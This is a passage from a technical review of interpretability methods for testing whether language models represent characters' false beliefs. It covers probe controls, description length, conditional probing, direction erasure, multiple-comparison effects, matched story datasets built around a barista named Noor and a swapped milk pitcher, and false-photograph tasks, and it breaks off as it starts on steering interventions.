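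Memorised statements would explain the difference, just as words like "India" may explain the results for the shuffled LLaMA. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true for Noor in the text where she sees the swap and false in the one where she doesn't, so a probe that memorises the label from one text will get the other wrong. Keeping all four texts from each story in the same split would prevent this. Bortoletto and colleagues got the same low scores when they reproduced the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and they found that the original code replaces every accuracy below 50% with 50%.

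This kind of leakage lowers protagonist accuracy, so it can't explain the high scores of the best heads, but it would raise oracle accuracy. In the world of Noor's story, the statement about almond milk is true whether or not she sees the swap, so a probe that memorised it would label the held-out text correctly. If 80% of the texts were in the training set, about 80% of the held-out texts would have a counterpart there. A probe that memorised perfectly would get all of those right and half of the rest, or 90% in total. Some of the 95% oracle accuracy in Pythia-70M may therefore come from memorised statements. A control with one coin toss per story could test this, but a control that shuffles labels across individual texts could not.

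### Fewer dimensions and altered prompts

In their second control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the number of weights a probe could use. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. These probes generally recovered most of the original accuracy with far fewer dimensions. When they repeated the permuted-label control with 100 and 1,000 components, the probes again scored at chance.

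A probe with 100 weights can memorise much less than one with 8,192, so this result is evidence against memorisation, but not against confounds, which can also take up very few dimensions. Three directions are enough to encode whether Noor saw the swap, which milk the statement names, and the combination of the two. If a simple cue such as "does not see" has a large effect on the activations, it may well be among the top components.

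Bortoletto and colleagues also tested four changes to the prompt, none of which should affect the correct label.

| Variation | Change to Noor's story | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | States before the swap that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher |
| Time specification | Adds "In the end" to the statement | Generally lower |
| Random | Puts ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
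| Misleading | Adds a statement from another story, such as "The water valve is closed." | Lower in all models |

The researchers had expected the time specification to help. Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, falling only to around 95% with misleading statements. They concluded that the models represent the facts robustly but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

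None of the four variations separates belief from its correlates. In every version, the protagonist label is true exactly when *s* equals *a*, so a probe that detected this combination without any representation of belief would face the same changes. A drop in accuracy could reflect the loss of information about what Noor saw, or of the combination of that information with the statement. Training a probe for *a* on each variation would help to distinguish these two cases.

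Another problem with the misleading variation is where the probe reads. In the published example, an unrelated statement about a water valve follows the one about milk, and the probe reads the last token of the whole text. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the activations up to the end of the milk statement are the same as in the original prompt. The extra statement therefore can't have damaged anything the model had already represented there. It only moved the probe to a token where the model was processing the statement about the valve.

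The statement in the example prompts is "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk," whereas the statements Zhu and colleagues use describe only the milk. The words "Noor believes" are the same in every item, so they can't predict the label by themselves. But they direct the model to Noor's belief, so the probe no longer measures what a model computes about it unprompted.

### A perfect probe for the word "believes"

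Whatever the level at which a researcher randomises the labels, the new labels have no connection with the character's belief. They also have no connection with the variables that go with it. Suppose that one set of activations carries only the character's belief, and another carries only a confound that matches the label in every story. With labels shuffled across individual texts, we would get these results:

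| What the activations carry | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's belief | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| A confound that matches the label | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Nothing related to the label | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The first two rows are identical, so we can't use selectivity to determine which kind of activations we have. High selectivity supports only the conclusion that something in the activations varies with the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws the stronger conclusion that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

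In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," with the two clauses in random order. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at the colour words to tell whether each colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28. They kept related items on the same side of the train-test split, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance.

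By the usual standard, this probe is almost perfectly selective. But the words before the colour give the answer, since one clause contains "believes" and the other begins with "In reality". A program that searched each clause for "believes" would also score 100%. An attention head in the first layer could attend to that word, which may be why the probe scores 100% from layer 1 onwards. The model might also represent blue as the colour in Anna's mind, but the probe would score the same if it didn't.

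Steele and colleagues use this probe to show that information about the type of clause is present at the colour word, even though interventions there, described in a later section, failed to separate belief from reality. They don't claim that the probe reads belief, and they note that they ran it on only one model. A researcher could make it a better test of belief by training it on "believes" and testing it on sentences that express Anna's belief about the colour in other ways, such as "Anna would call the cup blue."

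### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measure this effort in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice must send him the labels. If a simple rule connects the two, she can send the rule and then a few corrections. The total length of her message is

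$$L = L_{\text{probe}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid v_i)$$

The sum is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits, and $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the probe. A probe that needs many precise weights to fit the labels therefore has a long code, even if it is accurate.

In practice, a method called online coding avoids having to describe the weights. Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, she and Bob both train the same probe on everything sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. If there are *K* classes and the first block contains $n_1$ labels, the length is

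$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{k=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 q_{k-1}(y_j \mid v_j)$$

Here *S* is the number of blocks, $B_k$ is the set of items in block *k*, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block *k*. Bob has no probe when the first block arrives, so each label in it takes the full $\log_2 K$ bits. After that, a probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code.

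Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

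On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code for the real labels was shorter in all ten.

Description length could help interpret the nonlinear probes that Zhu and colleagues trained. If the activations already contain a direction for the combination of *a* and *s*, a probe only has to find it. If they contain *a* and *s* separately, the probe has to learn to combine them, which should take more examples or more complicated weights. Comparing the description length with that of an arbitrary combination, such as *s* with whether the story begins with "Alice", would give some idea of what counts as long.

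It can't reveal a confound, though. The number of bits that Alice can expect to save, compared with sending the labels without using the activations, is limited by the mutual information between the two:

$$H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[L] \le I(Y;V)$$

Information from a confound counts towards this limit as much as information about belief does. The probe for the belief clause would have a very short code because it could learn to detect "believes" from a handful of examples. A shortcut may have a shorter code than belief because it is simpler.

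### Controls that keep the confound

A researcher can test whether a dataset allows a shortcut by training a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. On the sentences about Anna's cup, a classifier that only checks for the word "believes" gets a perfect score.

A linear classifier that counts words would do badly on BigToM's protagonist label, because "not" and "almond" each contribute separately and the 75% ceiling applies. But the wording can still give the label away. Adding one feature, which records whether the text contains "does not see" and the statement names the last-mentioned milk, would let the classifier combine the cues and score 100% on stories written like Noor's. A low score from a text-only baseline therefore rules out only the shortcuts that its features can express. A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the probe uses it, because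 every label follows from the text somehow and a powerful enough classifier would always score 100%.

Another approach is to randomise the labels while preserving their relation to a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether intervening with an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The control probe can still learn how often each position succeeds, but nothing else. All 50 probes at the layers examined in the main text beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

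*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control for small networks trained on artificial tasks. The control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves any relation between label and position. On a task about nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, the score position alone would give, while the real probes scored 100%.

Shuffling the protagonist label in the same way, only among texts with the same values of *a* and *s*, changes nothing because all the texts in such a group have the same label. For example, the label is true in every story where the character misses the change and the statement names the old state. The control probe is therefore trained on the same data as the real one, and selectivity is exactly zero, whatever the model represents.

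### Conditional probing

Conditional probing measures how much the activations add to variables that a researcher already knows about. It compares two probes, one that receives only the known variables *b* and another that receives both *b* and the activation *v*. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of probes allowed, the gain is

$$G = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f(y \mid b)] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f(y \mid b, v)]$$

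Each term is the lowest average loss its probe can reach. A positive gain means the activations help predict the label even when the probe already has *b*.

To test for belief, a researcher might choose *b* = (*a*, *s*). Suppose first that the probes can compute any function. Because the protagonist label is true exactly when *a* equals *s*, a probe that receives both can predict it with certainty, so the first loss is zero. The second loss can't be negative, and the probe can always ignore *v*, so it is also zero:

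$$H(Y \mid a, s) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = I(Y; V \mid a, s) = 0$$

A model that represented Noor's belief perfectly and a model whose activations were random noise would both get this result. Collecting more stories of the same kind wouldn't change that.

The gain can be positive with linear probes. A linear probe that receives only *a* and *s* can do no better than assign each label a probability of one half, which gives a loss of one bit per text. If the activations contain a direction for the combination of *a* and *s*, the second loss can fall to nearly zero, for a gain of almost one bit. Linear conditional probing therefore tests whether the activations contain a combined term, as does comparing a linear probe's accuracy with the 75% ceiling. The access rule also produces such a term, so a positive gain can't show that the model represents belief.

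An unrestricted probe can find something more only if the data contain texts that agree on *a* and *s* but differ in what the character believes. Suppose that Noor sees the swap in half of the stories, and that a coworker phones to tell her about it in half of those where she misses it. When *a* is 0, *a* and *s* now leave one bit of uncertainty about the label. When *a* is 1, they still determine it. The average uncertainty is half a bit, so the activations can add at most that much information. If the researcher then adds the phone call to *b*, the gain falls back to zero because *b* again determines the label. Some set of facts in the story always determines the correct label, so conditional probing can rule out particular alternative explanations to belief, but not all of them at once.

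### Erasing the access direction

A researcher who suspects that a probe reads perceptual access could remove that information from the activations, then train a new probe for the protagonist label. The simplest method is to train a linear probe for *a*, scale its weights to a vector *u* of length 1, and subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

If the new protagonist probe is as accurate as the old one, it can't depend on the erased direction. But this is weaker evidence for belief than it seems. Add a combined term to the additive code from earlier, with all three directions at right angles:

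$$v = m + A\,p + S\,q + AS\,r$$

The variables *A* and *S* are +1 or −1, and the protagonist label is true when their product is +1. Erasing the direction *p* leaves

$$v' = m + S\,q + AS\,r$$

A linear probe can still read the label perfectly from *r*. This shows that the combination has its own direction, but following the access rule could also produce that direction. *r* still contains the information about access, because *S* squared is always 1, so multiplying *S* by *AS* gives *A*. A linear probe can't do this multiplication, but a probe with a hidden layer could, and so could the model's later layers.

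A drop in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because it might mean that the protagonist probe had been decoding access or that the directions for access and belief overlap, which is plausible if the model computes one from the other. If a probe only distinguishes true-belief from false-belief stories and the change always happens, the drop is guaranteed because the probe's label is *a* itself.

Erasing one direction may also not be enough, because the model could encode access along several, perhaps one for the negation and another for where Noor is standing. The researcher therefore has to keep erasing directions, training a new access probe after each erasure, until no new probe beats chance. *Refit the Probe* makes a related point in its full title, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Each erasure also removes anything else encoded along the same direction, so the researcher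 should compare the result with that of erasing the same number of random directions.

### The best of 1,024 heads

Zhu and colleagues drew their conclusions from the best of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads. With that many heads, some would score well by chance even if none carried information about the label.

Suppose we test each head on 100 balanced items. The number of correct answers *X* for a head at chance follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a particular head gets at least 66 right is only about 0.0009. But if the heads are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

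$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{1024} \approx 0.60$$

The probability that at least one head gets 67 right is 0.36, so the best head will typically score about 66%. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a threshold of 70 correct answers.

This effect shrinks as the number of test items grows. If all 1,024 heads performed at chance, the best would score about 58% on 400 items and about 55% on 1,000. On 37 items, a quarter of the 148 samples set aside for the GridToM probes, it would score about 76%.

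Real heads aren't independent, because they process the same texts and read from a shared residual stream. Their probes will often be right or wrong by chance on the same examples, so the best score will usually be lower than these figures. Shuffling the labels accounts for this dependence. A researcher can shuffle the labels, train all 1,024 probes on them, and record only the best held-out score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best head scores by luck alone. The researcher should compare the best score on the real labels with these scores rather than with 50%.

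The same problem affects comparisons between models. Bortoletto and colleagues use each model's best layer to describe how probe accuracy grows with model size. Pythia-70M has six layers, while Llama-2-70B has 80. If probes performed at chance on 100 test items and their results were independent across layers, the best of six layers would score about 56% and the best of 80 about 62%. Neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so the real advantage of having more layers is probably smaller. It is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between Pythia-12B's 60% and Llama-2-13B's 80%, since these models have 36 and 40 layers.

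A simpler remedy is to choose the best head or layer on one set of texts and report its accuracy on another. A head that ranked best by chance will score about 50% on the second set. With BigToM, the second set should contain different stories, not just different versions of the same ones, so that statements repeated from the training set can't raise the probe's accuracy.

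## Datasets that separate belief from its correlates

If a confound accompanies belief in every story, no choice of probe or control task can separate the two, so researchers have to write different stories. A matched contrast is a set of texts that differ in one variable while the others stay constant or balanced. Ideally the versions differ in a single clause, and a program can check this. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, confirmed that their two grid layouts were bit-for-bit identical except for the state of the agent in question.

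### Extending the Noor story

In the standard story, the coworker always swaps the milk. In a second version, the coworker "almost swaps the oat milk for almond milk" but leaves the pitcher as it was. This version still names both milks and, unlike the musician story, gives Noor something relevant to see or miss. The variable *a* now records whether Noor watches the coworker at the pitcher, so it can be 0 or 1 whether or not the swap happens. The words "does not see" therefore also appear in a story where Noor is right about the milk.

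The next factor is what Noor hears afterwards. If she missed the swap, a colleague may tell her that the pitcher now holds almond milk. If she saw it, he may falsely tell her that somebody has since put the oat milk back. She believes him in both cases.

Finally, each story needs a second wording that names the two milks in the opposite order. The colleague's message also needs to name both milks and have their order reversed, because if it named only one, that milk would be both the last mentioned and the one Noor believes in.

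| Story | *e* | *a* | Told? | Milk in the pitcher | Noor believes | Is her belief true? | "Almond milk", protagonist label | "Almond milk", oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, she sees it | 1 | 1 | no | almond | almond | yes | true | true |
| Swap, she misses it | 1 | 0 | no | almond | oat | no | false | true |
| Swap, she misses it but hears of it | 1 | 0 | yes | almond | almond | yes | true | true |
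| Swap, she sees it but is misinformed | 1 | 1 | yes | almond | oat | no | false | true |
| No swap, she watches | 0 | 1 | no | oat | oat | yes | false | false |
| No swap, she does not watch | 0 | 0 | no | oat | oat | yes | false | false |

The labels for "oat milk" are reversed, and the order of mention does not affect any label. With two wordings and two statements, one template yields 24 texts.

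Steele and colleagues used a similar design to test models' answers. In one version, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben." In the other, Carol sees Ben but not Anna. The model completes a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't succeed by checking whether "not" is present. Swapping the names changed the answer in 98.5% to 99.5% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B.

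They also randomised who painted first and scored the two orders separately. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders. They attribute a gap this large to recency of mention. The three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in both orders.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the text gave the colour a character believed an object to be, then described somebody painting it another colour. The model answered with the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw this happen, and with the original colour in 84% when she didn't. A bias towards the most recently mentioned colour would have favoured the new colour in both conditions. When the text repeated the original belief after she had seen the object repainted, the model always gave the repeated colour, so it was not simply following whatever she saw.

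### Scoring each cell separately

Crossing the swap with access doesn't by itself remove the shortcuts. Suppose a probe predicts whether Noor's belief is true, and the test contains equal numbers of the four stories in which nobody tells her anything. Her belief is false in only one of them. The table shows how accurate different ways of predicting the label would be.

| The probe reads | Swap, seen | Swap, missed | No swap, watching | No swap, not watching | Average |
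|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, always "true" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Only whether she watches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Only whether the swap happens | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the proportions doesn't help. Let $w_{ea}$ be the share of test items in each cell. The probe that reads access is wrong only when *e* and *a* are both 0, and the probe that reads the event is wrong only when both are 1. Their accuracies are therefore

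$$\text{access: } 1 - w_{00}, \qquad \text{event: } 1 - w_{11}$$

Both probes would fall to 50% only if each of these two cells made up half of the test. But Noor is right in both cells, so always answering "true" would then score 100%. If false beliefs make up half of the test instead, $w_{00}$ and $w_{11}$ add up to at most one half, so at least one of the two probes still scores 75% or more.

Accuracy in each cell reveals both shortcuts at once, because each one fails completely somewhere. However, even a perfect score in all four cells wouldn't show that the model combines the two variables. The rule

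$$f = a - e + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

is negative only when the swap happens and Noor misses it. A linear probe can therefore get every cell right from an additive code, by weighing two separate facts against each other. The 75% ceiling for the protagonist label doesn't apply here.

A better target is the content of the protagonist's belief, such as which milk she thinks is in the pitcher. The researcher can pair each story with both statements and label each statement by whether the protagonist believes it, as Zhu and colleagues did. When seen and missed swaps are equally common, a probe that relies on any single variable can't score above 50%, but the access rule still scores 100%.

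The access rule also fails in both stories with messages. It predicts oat milk when Noor missed the swap but heard about it, and almond milk when she saw the swap but was misinformed. With equal numbers of the four swap stories, its accuracy is 50%. A probe that predicts almond milk only when Noor gets a message also scores 50%, as does one that always predicts the milk in the pitcher. A probe that does well on all four stories must be reading something that reflects both what Noor saw and what she heard.

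It could still be following the rule that she always believes the latest evidence to reach her. That rule is much closer to belief than the access rule, and distinguishing it from belief would require stories in which she has a reason to distrust the latest evidence.

### One story, two characters

A story can also serve as its own control if the researcher asks about another character. When a coworker replaces the oat milk in the pitcher with almond milk, the coworker knows about the swap, but Noor may not. A probe could then be tested on "According to Noor, the pitcher contains oat milk" and "According to the coworker, the pitcher contains oat milk." The story is the same word for word, so all activations before the name are identical.

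This second-character control holds constant every cue that belongs to the story as a whole, including the swap, the phrase "does not see" and the order of the milks in the text. A probe that relies only on such cues will give the same output for both characters. When Noor has missed the swap, that output is right for one character and wrong for the other, so the probe's accuracy across the two is 50%.

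The coworker is an imperfect comparison because she always knows the truth. A probe could learn that whoever changes something knows about it, without tracking what anybody else saw. Adding another barista, Eli, solves this problem. In one version "Noor sees the swap but Eli does not," and in the other "Eli sees the swap but Noor does not." Each barista is right about the milk in one version and wrong in the other, and neither makes the swap.

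Even this design can't separate belief from a stored record of each named person's access. A model might store that Noor missed the swap and that Eli saw it, look up the name in the statement, and apply the access rule. *Perceptions to Beliefs* asked models to list this kind of information. A probe that passes the control has found something specific to the right person, which is necessary but not sufficient for belief tracking. If a colleague then tells only Noor about the swap, her belief no longer matches her access, while Eli's still does.

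### Asking about the character who moved the object

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, applied a second-character control to the 192 passages with balanced order of mention. They tested the models' answers rather than using probes, and tracked those answers across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They used four Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and three OLMo 2 models (1, 7 and 13 billion). The OLMo 2 models had been trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens by the end of the first stage of training, and the Pythia models on only about 0.3 trillion.

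In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out. The usual question is where David thinks the wine is or where he goes to get it. The table gives the percentage of passages in which each model favoured the old location, calculated from the accuracies that Rivière and colleagues report. The figures are averages over the checkpoints, including early ones at which the models had learned little.

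| Model | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 67.5% | 49.7% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 61.8% | 46.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 51.9% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 39.9% | 39.8% | 28.8% | 31.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42.5% | 42.7% | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 52.0% | 52.2% | 46.2% | 42.3% |

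A model that tracks David's belief should favour the old location much more often when he missed the move. Pythia-12B barely distinguished the two cases. It leaned towards the new location in both, so its accuracy was 34% on false-belief passages and 64% on true-belief passages. The two larger OLMo 2 models distinguished the cases after "thinks", and their overall accuracy rose late in the first stage of training. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text. However, the two model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of those differences.

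The control replaced David's name in the last sentence with Marta's. She moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge. OLMo 2 13B was the best model on the ordinary questions, but it favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The only other model to make this mistake was Pythia-14M, which is about a thousand times smaller.

OLMo 2 13B also favored the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, even though the question was about Marta. We would expect this if a cue about David affects the answer for anybody in the story. In the regression, the effect of David's knowledge on the log odds was 1.35, while the effect of the verb "thinks" was 3.19. Some of the model's apparent success with David's false beliefs may therefore come from cues that aren't specific to him.

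Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that always reports where the wine is would get every question about Marta right. Pythia-12B and Pythia-6.9B favoured the right location for Marta, but they also leaned towards it for David, whether or not he had seen the move. The control is informative only alongside the questions about David, because the answers for Marta and David should differ when he missed the move and agree when he saw it.

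Rivière and colleagues also asked factual questions about the same passages. OLMo 2 13B correctly answered where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put it in its first location, the model favoured the character who moved it later. It made the same error after the researchers reworded the questions to differ only in the location. So the model did better on David's beliefs than on the event those beliefs came from. This is odd if it infers the beliefs from a record of who did what.

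### False photographs

Noor's false belief is also outdated information, and a model may represent outdated information in the same way whether or not anybody believes it. The false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik introduced in 1990, tests this. Somebody photographs an object, the object is then moved, and the question is where the object is in the photograph. The answer conflicts with the present facts, as in a false-belief story, but nobody's belief is involved.

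A supplement to *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) lists 16 scenarios that adapt the false-photograph task for language models. In one, a traffic camera photographs a black car that is later painted red, and the question is whether the camera shows a black car. Other questions are about the present, such as whether visitors can still see carvings that have crumbled since they were pictured on souvenirs. Because the set includes both kinds, a model can't succeed by always choosing the outdated state.

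The photograph of the black car is still a correct record of how the car looked before the repainting, whereas Noor's belief is about what is in the pitcher now, so it is wrong if she missed the swap. A label is a closer match to a belief because it is also about the current contents. Suppose a machine prints "oat milk" on the pitcher when Noor fills it, and after the swap either prints a new label or doesn't. The statement "According to the label, the pitcher contains oat milk" is true exactly when the label wasn't updated, just as the corresponding statement about Noor is true when she missed the swap.

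A researcher could train a probe on statements about Noor and test it on statements about the label. If the probe does equally well on both, it detects a representation of information that can go out of date, and there is no reason to call it a representation of belief. If it fails on the statements about the label, it may be specific to minds, or it may depend on words that occur only in stories about what people see.

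Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used false-photograph stories to look for parts of a model that support theory of mind. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions involved in thinking about minds by comparing activity during false-belief and false-photograph stories. One of their datasets, LatentBeliefs, has two kinds of story about mental states (false beliefs and desires) and four kinds of control story (outdated pictures and documents, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and hidden mechanical causes). GPT-5 wrote 100 stories of each kind. In one control story, a transit agency changes a bus's departure time after the schedule has been printed, and the question is what departure time the printed schedule shows.

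For each unit in a model, meaning one number in a layer's output, they compared its activation in stories about mental states and in control stories. The *t*-statistic measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation around them. A simple version of the method pools all the control stories. A stricter version computes the statistic for every pair of one target set and one control set, and keeps the lowest:

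$$m_i = \min_{j,k} \, t\left(i, T_j, C_k\right)$$

Here $T_j$ is a set of stories about mental states and $C_k$ is a set of control stories. The strict version matters for false photographs because a unit can pass the pooled comparison merely by responding more to false beliefs than to descriptions of penguins. To pass the strict comparison, it must also respond more to false beliefs than to outdated schedules.

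Tsvilodub and colleagues then set the selected units to zero in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the effect with zeroing an equal number of the least responsive units. Zeroing the units selected with LatentBeliefs reduced theory-of-mind accuracy more. With pooled controls, the estimated difference was 0.27 on their regression's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.40. With the strict selection, which required units to pass the false-photograph comparison, it was 0.14, and the interval reached down to 0.00. The evidence is therefore weaker for the strictly selected units, although the difference between the two methods was not itself statistically credible.

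The researchers mainly wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to understand irony, hints and other indirect language. Zeroing the units damaged both, which they regard as suggestive evidence that it does. But in 13 models they tested further, zeroing the units from LatentBeliefs did the most damage to entity tracking, which in their test meant saying which box contains which object. The units are therefore not specific to reasoning about minds, and some of their effect on false-belief questions may come from tracking objects.

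Even the strict comparison has a confound that matching would remove. The false-belief stories contain both a person and a conflict with the facts, while the schedules contain only the conflict and the descriptions of people contain only the person. A unit that responded a little to people and a little to conflicts would be most active in the false-belief stories, even if it didn't represent anyone's belief. Noor's label avoids this problem because the same people appear in the same story.

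In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared beliefs with paintings, dreams, the past and other contexts. Their texts gave an object one colour in reality and another in one of nine such contexts. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes read the second colour with 89% to 95% accuracy in all nine, against 25% for guessing. The researchers also trained an intervention to switch the model's answer to the colour in a hypothetical context, then applied it unchanged to other contexts, including beliefs. It switched 81% to 85% of the answers there, compared with 28% to 38% for a random intervention of the same size.

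The model seems to use much the same mechanism for what Alice believes as for what was true yesterday. However, the texts stated each belief outright, as in "Alice believes the cup is green," so the results show how a model may store a belief, but not how it works one out from what a character saw.

### Training on some stories and testing on others

Separating belief from its correlates in the test set may be enough, even if the training set confounds them. A researcher could train a probe for the protagonist's belief only on true-belief stories and test it only on false-belief ones. A probe that tracks the facts will score close to 0%, and one that tracks the protagonist's belief will score close to 100%.

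A high score would be impressive, but a low one proves little. Take the activations with a combined term from the previous section:

$$v = m + A\,p + S\,q + AS\,r$$

In true-belief stories *A* is always 1, so the texts whose label is "true" differ from the others along $q + r$. With equal noise in all directions, this is the direction the probe will learn. In false-belief stories *A* is −1, and apart from a constant that the probe's threshold absorbs, the probe's score is

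$$(q + r) \cdot S(q - r) = S\left(|q|^2 - |r|^2\right)$$

The right answer there has the opposite sign to *S*, so the probe is right only if *r*, the combined term, is longer than *q*, the term for the true state. A model could represent Noor's belief well and still fail the test because it represents the facts more prominently. The higher accuracy of oracle probes suggests that many models do represent the facts more prominently.

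Holding out whole families of stories tests for other shortcuts. Even when all versions of Noor's story stay on the same side of the split, different stories about, say, spoiled food may share words that predict the label. Under a stricter split, the probe would train on stories in which somebody replaces a substance and be tested on stories in which an object moves or a package has a misleading label. This test will not detect a probe that uses the access rule, because the rule works in most of these families.

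The last thing to hold out is the wording that indicates whether a character perceived the change. A researcher could train a probe on "sees" and "does not see" and test it on stories in which Noor is in the stockroom or has her back turned. If its accuracy falls sharply, it probably relied on the phrase. *MuSeToM* (2026) is useful for extending this test beyond sight, with 2,415 cues across six senses, written for stories from BigToM and another benchmark, OpenToM. For example, Noor might miss the swap but taste almond when she tries the coffee. A probe that had learned only about seeing would still classify her as believing the milk is oat.

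Varying the wording can considerably reduce a probe's accuracy even when the probe still detects a real signal. When Steele and colleagues used four phrasings for each of their nine contexts instead of one, probe accuracy for the second colour fell to between 69% and 84%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 25% to 27%, so the colour was still readable, but some of the original accuracy had depended on the fixed wording.

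The table lists the controls from this section and the previous ones. "Excludes" means that a probe relying on that explanation alone would fail the test.

| Control | Excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per story | Memorised statements | Any variable that goes with belief |
| True-belief and false-belief stories scored separately | The true state of the world | The access rule |
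| Both orders of mention | The last-mentioned state | The true state, the access rule |
| Stories without the event, scored cell by cell | Access alone, the event alone | Access and the event as two separate facts |
| The same words in both versions | The mere presence of an absence marker | Access bound to a name |
| A second character in the same story | Cues that belong to the whole story | Access bound to a name |
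| Messages that contradict what the character saw | The access rule | A rule that the latest evidence wins |
| False photographs or labels | A general code for outdated information, if the probe does not transfer | Words specific to stories about people |
| Training on true beliefs, testing on false ones | The true state of the world, if the probe passes | The access rule; a failure is ambiguous |
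| Held-out story families | Repeated statements and shared vocabulary | Rules that work in every family |
| Held-out wording of access | Particular phrases such as "does not see" | Access, however the story expresses it |

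## Interventions that test which variable the model uses

Better datasets can narrow down what a probe reads, but they can't show whether the model uses it. A language model computes much more than it needs for any one answer, and a probe may pick up information that no later layer reads. Suppose the next component multiplies the activation *v* by a matrix of weights *W*, and that some direction *u* satisfies *Wu* = 0. Then for every number *c*,

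$$W(v + c\,u) = W v$$

A probe can read the direction *u* perfectly even when moving the activation along *u* has no effect on a given component. A later component may also read the information but give more weight to something else.

Researchers test for use by changing the activations, usually in one of three ways. Let the columns of *R* be directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that $RR^\top v$ is the part of *v* that lies in the subspace they span. Then

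$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{steering:} \quad & v' = v + \alpha\,\theta \\
\text{interchange:} \quad & v' = v + RR^\top (v_{\text{donor}} - v) \\
\text{ablation:} \quad & v' = v - RR^\top v
\end{aligned}
$$

Steering pushes the activation along a chosen direction *θ*. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation with the same part from another text, the donor. For example, a researcher could copy activations from the story in which Noor sees the swap into the one in which she misses it, and check whether the model's answer changes from oat milk to almond milk. Ablation removes part of the activation, which tests whether the model needs that part when it processes a text normally.

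An intervention that affects one kind of answer may not affect others. When Majumdar and colleagues steered vision-language models, answers about what an agent saw changed far more than answers about what the agent should do.

### Steering Mistral towards false beliefs

Zhu and colleagues steered the two models they had probed. In Mistral-7B-Instruct they chose the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes and added a multiple of the probe's weight direction to each head's output while the model generated its answer:

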